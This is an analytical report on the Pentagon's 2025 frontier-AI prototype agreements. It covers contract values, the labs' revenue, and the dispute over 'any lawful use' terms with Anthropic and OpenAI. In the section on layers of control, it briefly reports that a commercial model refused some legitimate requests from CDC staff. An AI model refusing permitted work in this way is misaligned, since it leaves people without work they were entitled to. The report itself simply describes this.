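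According to DoD's notice, the department obligated $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about 1% of the advertised $200 million, from its research and development budget for 2025. OpenAI could count on only that amount, because DoD had not promised to spend the other $198 million.

According to HigherGov, DoD had obligated only about $2.0 million on OpenAI's deal by the end of March 2026, and had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. The potential value in the database had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Breaking Defense (2025) had expected DoD to spend the money quickly because the completion date was then only about a year away, whereas many Pentagon technology contracts with huge headline values cover several years, sometimes a decade.

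The potential value that HigherGov lists for the agreement is about a hundredth of what DoD announced. The database probably counts only work that DoD has already ordered, and it may miss classified spending or purchases from OpenAI under other contracts. Still, it is the best public evidence about this agreement, and it shows no large payment in the month after OpenAI's models gained approval for classified networks.

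The rest of the $200 million depends on options, which let the government order more work on agreed terms but don't oblige it to. DoD's notice doesn't mention any options. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* calculated that the four awards would total $800 million if CDAO exercised every option, but cautioned that this "isn't guaranteed". DefenseScoop instead described the awards as indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency also chooses how much to buy, placing orders as its needs change. That conflicts with DoD's notices, which describe each award as a fixed-amount other transaction.

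In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, signed a smaller one-year prototype agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov gives its value as $3.5 million, all of it obligated. That is almost twice as much as had been committed under the $200 million agreement.

A ceiling can still indicate real demand. In September 2025, Scale AI, which was adapting Llama for military planning, won a DoD deal with a $100 million ceiling. By May 2026, DoD had replaced it with a $500 million deal. A Scale AI executive said in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. He had an interest in saying so, but DoD would have had little need for a higher ceiling if it had expected to stay well below the old one. OpenAI's executives could reasonably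 have hoped for a similar increase.

### The three awards of July 14

DoD published the next three awards on July 14, 2025. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic and Google Public Sector on the same terms as OpenAI, with a value of $200 million, $1,999,998 obligated and completion in July 2026. It lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco and doesn't mention xAI. But CDAO named xAI among the winners that day, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported xAI's own announcement. xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase.

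Together, the four agreements had a ceiling of $800 million and initial obligations of just under $8 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and CDAO all used the word "ceiling", as did Kelly (2025) in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, though not in the headline. DoD's formal notices instead gave a "value", which a reader who looked only at that figure could easily have mistaken for the price.

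The reported durations of the agreements also differ. Anthropic called its award a two-year agreement, and HigherGov listed AIQ Phase's as running until July 2027, a year after the completion date in DoD's notice. DoD has not publicly explained the difference. It may have expected the prototypes in the first year and reserved the second for further work.

DoD gave four competitors equal amounts, so it avoided choosing a favorite at the start and became less dependent on any one of them. Each lab knew that DoD was testing similar products from the other three and could later expand some agreements while letting others end.

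### What the released papers contain

The announcements revealed little about what the labs had promised to do, so The Intercept sued DoD under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers. Biddle (2026) described them on September 8 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and the legal group has posted them on its website. They include the original agreements with all four labs and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted.

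The agreements' stated purpose is for the labs to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from logistics and intelligence to combat.

All four agreements have a section on information sharing, much of which covers what DoD may give the labs. The Intercept quotes a list that includes benchmark datasets "for DoD use cases", DoD's plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. One purpose of the briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method, so a military one might measure how well a model summarizes intelligence reports.

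In return, the labs agreed to give DoD access to their best models, brief it on how those models performed and on where frontier AI was heading, and comment on its plans for adopting the technology. Google's agreement also provides for classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and for seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join DoD in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis. DoD hoped this contact would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

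The labs would also run exercises to forecast risks, including dangers that their own future products might pose. According to the contracts, DoD wanted these forecasts because the companies could anticipate the next wave of models and could help it "to avoid strategic surprise".

Software companies often show large customers their plans, and OpenAI had publicly offered government customers "insight into what's coming next" when it launched OpenAI for Government. But briefings on military threats, meant to influence what a company develops or releases, go well beyond a normal software sale.

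The critics quoted in The Intercept went further than the text. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, said that engineers were working "in lockstep" with DoD to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages The Intercept quotes mention autonomous systems but not targeting or killing. Goodfriend thinks the mention of autonomous systems casts doubt on the labs' later promises about autonomous weapons, but the term can also cover a supply drone or a program that defends a network. Her interpretation is plausible because the military has since used these companies' models to help find targets, though Claude reached the Maven targeting system through Palantir rather than this agreement.

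Khlaaf objected to the risk forecasts, saying that those the labs had produced so far contained little evidence and emphasized dangers that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and that independent assessors should do it instead. The conflict is real, especially when the same companies are advising DoD on how much AI to adopt. But a lab often knows what its next model can do before anyone outside has tested it, so DoD should still ask. The quoted clauses don't require DoD to accept the labs' answers. It matters whether DoD also checks them, and its reply to DefenseScoop left that unclear.

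Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February 27 amendment allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so the absence does not show that those companies accepted less oversight.

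### Customer, sponsor or partner in design

DoD was a customer for the labs' existing models and a sponsor of the prototypes, though $2 million per lab was very little. The information-sharing clauses also made it something like a partner in design. Labs routinely use benchmarks to compare versions of a model, and tend to keep the changes that raise its score. If DoD gives a lab a good set of military tasks, the lab can find out where its model does badly and train it to do better. This costs DoD almost nothing, so DoD could influence what a lab builds even if its contracts remained a tiny part of the lab's income.

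The benchmarks could also add to race pressure if DoD gave several labs the same tests and told them how they compared. The Intercept's account shows that DoD may share such datasets, but not that it has done so, that it has ranked the labs, or that a lab has changed its general models as a result.

The labs can also add to DoD's sense of urgency. When they project the future of AI and comment on DoD's adoption plans, they help a customer decide how much of their product it needs. An official who hears from four competing labs that much more capable models are coming may well conclude that DoD has to move faster.

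None of the quoted clauses lets DoD order a training run, fix a release date or veto a model, which are the kinds of powers it would need to direct the labs. If the agreements give DoD a stronger claim on the labs' development work, it is most likely in the redacted deliverables. One of these, in OpenAI's February amendment, concerns testing and refining "Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the section is readable only because DoD released a document asking for "minimal refusal rates", and that DoD and OpenAI call this document a draft.

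## How much defense money matters to the labs

A ceiling of $200 million over two years averages at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $47 billion in May 2026, so DoD's award would have supplied about 0.2% of it. For OpenAI, whose run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, the figure is about 0.5%.

The labs were smaller when they signed, and their size then is a fairer basis for judging their motives. Anthropic's sales from April to June 2025 were $787 million, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. That is about $3.1 billion a year, of which $100 million is about 3%. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was about $10 billion in June 2025, so its award was worth up to 1% of that.

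| Company and period | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April–June 2025, scaled to a year | $3.1 billion | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 run rate | Over $47 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, June 2025 run rate | About $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 run rate, later in the year | Over $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner), 2024 | About $350 billion | 0.03% |
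| SpaceX's AI business (xAI and X), 2025 | About $3.2 billion | 3% |

These shares would double if DoD spent the whole ceiling in the one year its formal notices gave for the work. DoD would then have accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's sales, which any company would notice. But DoD committed only about $2 million to each lab at the start. Anthropic took in that much every five and a half hours in mid-2025, and every 23 minutes a year later.

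The awards look even smaller beside what the labs spend. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so $100 million would have paid for five days of it. In May 2026, Anthropic also began renting data-center capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for investors, puts the price at $1.25 billion a month after an initial period at a reduced fee, so DoD's full $200 million would cover less than five days' rent. Anthropic has since enlarged the deal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December, and the $200 million would then cover about two days.

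Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers could cost up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of the agreements are conditional, so the total may be lower, but CNA reports that Anthropic will owe many of the payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. To cover them, it has to keep increasing its sales, which requires models that businesses prefer to its rivals'. This puts strong race pressure on the company, almost all of it commercial.

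### What the companies tell investors

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters article carried by Mint. Earlier in October 2026, Reuters had seen a copy of Anthropic's prospectus, the description of finances and risks that a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic made the prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public on October 26.

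Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). If the 1% refers to that year, all government agencies together paid Anthropic less than $46 million, and defense would account for only part of that. The total could be somewhat higher, because "government agency contracts" may leave out sales made through Palantir or Amazon. If the 1% refers to 2026 instead, it partly reflects President Trump's order in February that agencies stop using Anthropic's models. Either way, Anthropic doesn't depend on government money. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. Its seven co-founders will also keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so investors who wanted more defense revenue couldn't force the company to seek it.

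OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed for its share sale confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, and has put off the listing until 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025, verified by the Financial Times, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The two DoD agreements whose obligations are public, the CDAO prototype and the Cyber Command training deal, total about $5.5 million, or 0.04% of that revenue. Classified work and sales through Microsoft could raise the share, but they would have to be more than 20 times the public obligations for defense to reach 1% of revenue.

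xAI's position is different because of its owner. SpaceX absorbed xAI and the social network X in February 2026. Its revenue for 2025, counting all three businesses, was about $18.7 billion, and one-fifth of that came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) gives the exact share as 20.9%, or about $3.9 billion, and notes that no other customer accounted for more than 10%. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, and that it could lose existing work and new opportunities if they deteriorated.

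Most of this money has little to do with Grok. In 2025, SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program, and all five US cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. It also sells the government Starshield, a satellite network with military uses such as tracking targets. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) lists AI products among agencies' purchases, but after launches, spacecraft and satellites. The entire xAI segment, which includes X's advertising, brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026).

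The government therefore has leverage over xAI that it doesn't have over Anthropic or OpenAI, because a dispute about Grok could endanger billions of dollars in rocket contracts. But SpaceX also has leverage over the government, which relies on it for nearly all large military launches and so can't easily punish it. SpaceX warned investors that it might put its own plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. The government's share of SpaceX's revenue has also been falling, from 25.2% in 2023. Anthropic's original rent alone, at $15 billion a year, is nearly four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025. For now, a rival lab is on course to be a bigger customer of xAI's owner than the government is, although either company can end the rental arrangement with 90 days' notice.

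### Models for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA) made deals with the labs in August and September 2025. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Six days later, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok. GSA also made an arrangement with Meta, whose Llama models were already free.

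No lab can have wanted these deals for the immediate income, because every chatbot answer uses computing power and the labs lost money serving the government. They also gave up meaningful revenue. At $20 a month, the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, a million federal employees would bring in $240 million a year. That is more than twice the annual value of a DoD award, even if DoD spent the full ceiling.

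The labs probably charged so little mainly because they hoped agencies would come to depend on their products and later pay full price, a common strategy among software companies. An agency that has trained its staff on Claude and connected it to its files has a reason to renew when the year at $1 ends. The timing also suggests that the labs were watching each other. None of them could comfortably let a rival become the federal government's default chatbot. Each new offer after Anthropic's was slightly cheaper than the last, although a saving of 53 cents would not affect an agency's choice of model.

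This looks like commercial racing for a government customer. GSA encouraged it by negotiating for the whole government at once, which made a deal more valuable and being left out more worrying. But there is no public sign that GSA threatened a lab that wanted to charge more. The low prices show that a lab may accept a government deal for reasons that don't appear in its revenue, so the tiny shares in the table aren't enough to determine how much these deals matter to the labs.

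### Whether a Pentagon contract impresses other customers

A bank that knows the Pentagon trusts Claude with classified information may feel safer giving Claude its records. If enough businesses reason this way, a $2 million defense contract could lead to commercial sales worth far more than $2 million.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a rough test of this theory, since the company publicly lost DoD's endorsement in the first quarter, when DoD labelled it a supply-chain risk. In the second quarter, its sales were $11.6 billion, almost 15 times the figure a year earlier. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 950. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), customers of this size supplied 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026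 and include the ten largest companies in the Fortune 500.

Most businesses didn't need the Pentagon's approval to buy Claude. Much of Anthropic's growth came from companies that used Claude to write software and could judge the code for themselves. But the test can't show how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. This disclosure is evidence that an official warning against a supplier may well frighten customers, even if an official endorsement does little to attract them.

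A defense contract can also deter customers. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that SpaceX has acknowledged risks from its close ties to the US government. Foreign buyers in particular may not want a supplier that seems close to the American military. Credibility is a plausible motive for seeking defense contracts, but there's little evidence that it has earned the labs anything.

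### Access to officials and to secret work

Labs have good reason to want influence over AI policy, because export rules, safety requirements and power plant permits can each change a lab's income by far more than $100 million a year. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer until the department lifted them. A lab might sensibly do some unprofitable defense work to stay on good terms with a government that has this much power over its business.

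The prototype agreements give the labs regular contact with defense officials and a chance to comment on DoD's plans, but a lab doesn't seem to need one to get into the White House. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the president's chief of staff there in April 2026, while the government was still trying to blacklist his company. Valinsky, in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, links the meeting to Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. Amodei also had dinner with President Trump that autumn. Officials apparently wanted to talk to him because of what his company could build, whether or not it had a contract. Neither meeting shows that he changed a policy, and Trump has largely rejected his calls for regulation. The labs with contracts also have access, but no published record links a particular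 policy to it.

There is better evidence that labs value access to classified networks. A lab can't do classified work without the government's permission, however good its model is, and the work may teach it things about military users that it couldn't learn elsewhere. In May 2026, DoD announced agreements to use the tools of seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a smaller AI developer. All seven accepted "lawful operational use", so OpenAI, Google and SpaceX considered access worth having on those terms.

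The published obligations don't yet support Valinsky's claim that Anthropic was missing out on "substantial revenue" that its competitors could now earn. A better argument is that a company outside these networks has little chance of winning later DoD contracts for them. But access was worth more when Claude was the only large model on the networks. With seven companies approved, each faces more competition for the same work, and DoD can more easily do without any one of them.

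### Future budgets

Executives may care more about what DoD will spend in 2030 than about what it spent in 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 gave defense about $150 billion on top of its regular budget, to be spent by September 2029. Valinsky reports that technology companies have been competing for the Act's funding for AI and offensive cyber operations.

Only a little of that money is an obvious match for a frontier lab. The law provides $250 million for "the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem" and another $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI. A further $1 billion is for offensive cyber operations, where models that write code could be useful, but it also has to cover people, equipment and other software. Other sums described as AI funding are for particular machines or industries, such as $450 million for applying autonomy and AI to shipbuilding and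 $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems. The law also provides $1.4 billion to expand small-drone manufacturing. None of these provisions mentions frontier models. If the labs won both $250 million sums in full and spread the work over four years, they would share $125 million a year.

DoD's 2026 budget request had a similar balance. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which news reports often described as AI spending. About $12 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles, and most of the rest was for software to make them work together. The administration counted money from the budget law toward its total request, so adding the two sums could double-count some of the money. Anduril and other drone makers stand to gain much more from this spending than OpenAI or Anthropic do, although a lab could earn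 part of it by supplying software to a drone maker.

Defense spending on AI models could still grow quickly. Scale AI's contract ceiling rose fivefold in about eight months, and GenAI.mil has given DoD more than a million potential paying users. But commercial revenue has been growing even faster, which weakens the case that hopes of defense growth drive the labs. To supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 level, DoD would have to buy about $4.6 billion of AI a year from the company, more than the entire US government paid SpaceX in 2025.

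## Who decides what the military may do with a model

In fall 2025, DoD and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By the end of February 2026, the government had blacklisted the company over the disagreement. Usage restrictions are only one of several limits on what the military can do with a model, and how much these two bans mattered depends on how strong the other limits are.

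### The layers of control

The law binds DoD whatever its contracts contain. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulate spying. Congress usually needs months or years to change a statute. But government lawyers interpret the law first, often in secret, and their interpretation stands until a court or Congress overrules it. The president can also sign a new executive order to replace an existing one, such as Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence gathering.

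DoD also has its own rules, and the most important one for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with rigorous testing before anyone uses the weapon. DoD can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. It may be able to waive parts of it even faster through a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. The board has authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, and the directive isn't a statute. Hegseth didn't mention the directive, but he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers.

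A contract can forbid things that the law allows. Neither side can change it alone, but they can change it quickly if both agree, as OpenAI and DoD did when they amended their February 2026 agreement within three days. If they disagree, the old terms stay in force until the contract ends or one side terminates it.

A lab can quickly rewrite its public usage policy, as OpenAI did in January 2024, but the policy binds DoD only if a contract incorporates it. Anthropic had a separate policy for the companies whose platforms brought Claude to DoD. By January 2026, that policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the blacklisting. The policy was much looser than the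 exceptions Anthropic had published, though it had always contained the two bans. While those bans were in force, DoD gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it evidently didn't consider them a security problem then.

The last layer is the model itself and the software around it. Labs train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals take effect immediately, without anyone consulting a contract. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this. To change a trained refusal in Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which DoD and its cloud providers test before approving. Classifiers are easier to update, provided the lab still runs them.

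Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the newsletter writer thezvi writes instead that classifiers could refuse requests and Anthropic's engineers could watch queries. The court's version is more reliable because the government didn't challenge it, despite having a strong reason to. If the court is right, Anthropic's two bans worked only as long as DoD chose to obey them.

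### What the "any lawful use" clause removes

In his January strategy, Hegseth wrote that DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until about July 8, to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services.

A lab that accepts the clause can't apply its own usage policy to DoD or hold the department to a contractual ban on any legal use. The law and DoD policy still apply, but the government writes the policy, and its own lawyers make the initial decision about what the law allows. IHRB's *Anthropic’s line in the sand*, a commentary from a human rights institute, asks which law "lawful" refers to and who interprets it. During an operation, the interpreter will nearly always be a DoD lawyer.

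The effect on the model's refusals is less clear. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that a lab under this clause would break the contract if it deliberately built safeguards to refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. He doesn't vouch for the theory. If it is correct, a lab's contract must specifically ban a lawful use before the lab can safely train or filter a model against it. DoD has also asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse.

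Hegseth ordered the clause for every AI contract, which would include contracts with intermediaries such as Palantir, so a lab couldn't keep stricter rules by selling through a partner. The clause doesn't commit DoD to doing everything the law permits, though, and Hegseth could reasonably say that it only treats software like other equipment.

### The negotiation with Anthropic

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, DoD's under secretary for research and engineering and a former Silicon Valley executive. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) notes that Michael had held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, according to financial disclosures reported by The Guardian and ProPublica.

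In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. Afterwards, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and DoD saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael later recalled worrying that a guardrail or refusal might endanger troops in the next such operation, and he took this concern to Hegseth.

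Michael's court declaration appears to describe the same exchange, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told DoD before the blacklisting that he didn't object to that use.

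The January 9 strategy made DoD's demand a general rule while the talks were still under way. On January 15, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits, which he said were based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He also repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier. Michael wrote that the guardrails were "just not workable", rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

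Both sides argued their case in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that DoD would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that DoD had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, DoD would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for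 national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. The same day, he told Michael that DoD's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex". On Friday afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation soon afterwards.

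The two sides may have been closer to agreement than their language suggested. thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, thinks they had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. One dispute was over DoD's promise to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this phrase would let DoD decide that no override was appropriate. On March 4, after the designation was signed, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft.

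### Elected officials and their suppliers

DoD's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the Secretary of Defense, and Congress controls the military's budget and can outlaw any use of AI. The public didn't elect Amodei and can't vote him out. If his company's policy could forbid something the law allows, a private executive would be limiting what elected officials may order in the country's defense. Hegseth argued that such decisions belong to the commander in chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying that a company can't sell AI to DoD and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

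Another, practical argument is that officers plan operations around the tools they have, so they need to know in advance that those tools will work. "Mass surveillance" has no settled definition in American law, so a lawyer might have to decide in the middle of an operation whether a search was large enough to count. Michael said that in the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told DoD to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. If the military used several suppliers, the commander might also have to know whose policy covered each step of the operation.

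The court record weakens the practical argument. Anthropic had no kill switch, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic claimed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, as far as it knew, the two bans had not affected any government mission. DoD still had some reason to worry. The CDC's trouble with the commercial model showed that refusals can interfere with legitimate government work, and DoD would depend on Anthropic for the next version of Claude.

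Anthropic could reply to the accountability objection that declining to sell a product for one purpose isn't commanding the army. DoD could still buy a different model, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. But this reply is less convincing when one company has the only model on the classified networks, as Anthropic then did.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that DoD, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued for banning mass surveillance because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. Lawmakers who allowed the purchases may never have considered what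 would happen when analysis became so easy.

Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company had never tested Claude for either of the uses it banned. Anthropic offered to work with DoD to make models reliable enough for weapons, but Amodei said the department didn't accept.

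His argument about weapons depends on how reliable models are, which testing could establish, and it would no longer hold if they became reliable enough. DoD could reply that Directive 3000.09 already requires the tests. The argument about surveillance becomes stronger as models improve. It is also more vulnerable to DoD's point about democracy, since the data purchases remain legal even though members of both parties in Congress have objected to them. Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than Congress had adopted. A company may reasonably do that with its own product, but it can't expect to succeed if a competitor will sell without the rule.

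### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI began negotiating for classified work on Wednesday, February 25, and reached a deal on Friday, within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI said that it wanted to reduce the tension between DoD and the labs, and that it had asked DoD to offer every lab the same terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI had not discussed terms with Anthropic because it believed antitrust law prevented the two companies from doing so. DoD was negotiating with both, which gave it the advantage that any large buyer has over competing suppliers, and the deadline increased that advantage.

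The February text lets DoD use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but adds limits, most of which refer to existing law or DoD policy. On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI published stronger wording on surveillance and said DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Lab's control during use |
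|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | None after deployment |
| DoD's public demand | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Not specified |
| OpenAI, February 27 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing legal authorities | Model may not independently direct weapons where law or DoD policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the classifiers, in the cloud only |
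| OpenAI, March 2 | Adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible for technical controls, since Anthropic had none after deployment. But Anthropic's written bans were stronger, because they applied even where the law and DoD policy allowed the use. OpenAI gave up some of that protection in exchange for a chance to block forbidden requests itself. The value of that exchange depends on whether DoD will let OpenAI's software block a request that DoD's lawyers say is legal. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the software, but it hasn't published the clause that would prove it.

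The companies also disagree about whether OpenAI's cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the rule makes no difference because the model would be in the cloud anyway. A drone with a data link could in principle receive its target from a distant data center, so the rule is most useful against weapons that must operate without a connection.

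### Whether citing the law adds a limit

If a contract requires DoD to obey the law, illegal use of the model is also a breach of contract. OpenAI could therefore terminate its contract if the department used its model for an illegal wiretap. But the company would first have to find out about the wiretap, and the requirement does not forbid any use that was already legal.

Existing law would be a stronger limit if the contract kept its current standards in force even after the law changed. OpenAI says its agreement does this by referring to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must still meet those standards if the government later relaxes them. That would be valuable protection against a department that can rewrite its own directives. But almost all the legal opinions that thezvi had seen rejected this interpretation.

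The published wording mostly supports the skeptics. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, so a lawyer could argue that DoD must keep following that version's testing rules. But the limit on directing weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and that phrase has no date. If DoD dropped such a requirement, the limit would cover fewer uses. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times.

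The March amendment goes further than existing law by mentioning "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called this a new and needed restriction if DoD applied it in good faith. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but here he was crediting Anthropic's rival. Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi also quotes, considered the amendment a significant improvement regarding surveillance but noted that it did not address weapons.

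The ban's qualifiers leave DoD room to argue about what it prohibits. It covers "intentionally" spying on Americans, and intelligence agencies have long held that they may collect Americans' data incidentally while pursuing foreigners. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called this the "get out of jail free card". The ban also applies "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that it allows whatever those laws allow at the time. The sentence about bought data records what "the Department understands" the limit to mean, which is unusual wording for a prohibition.

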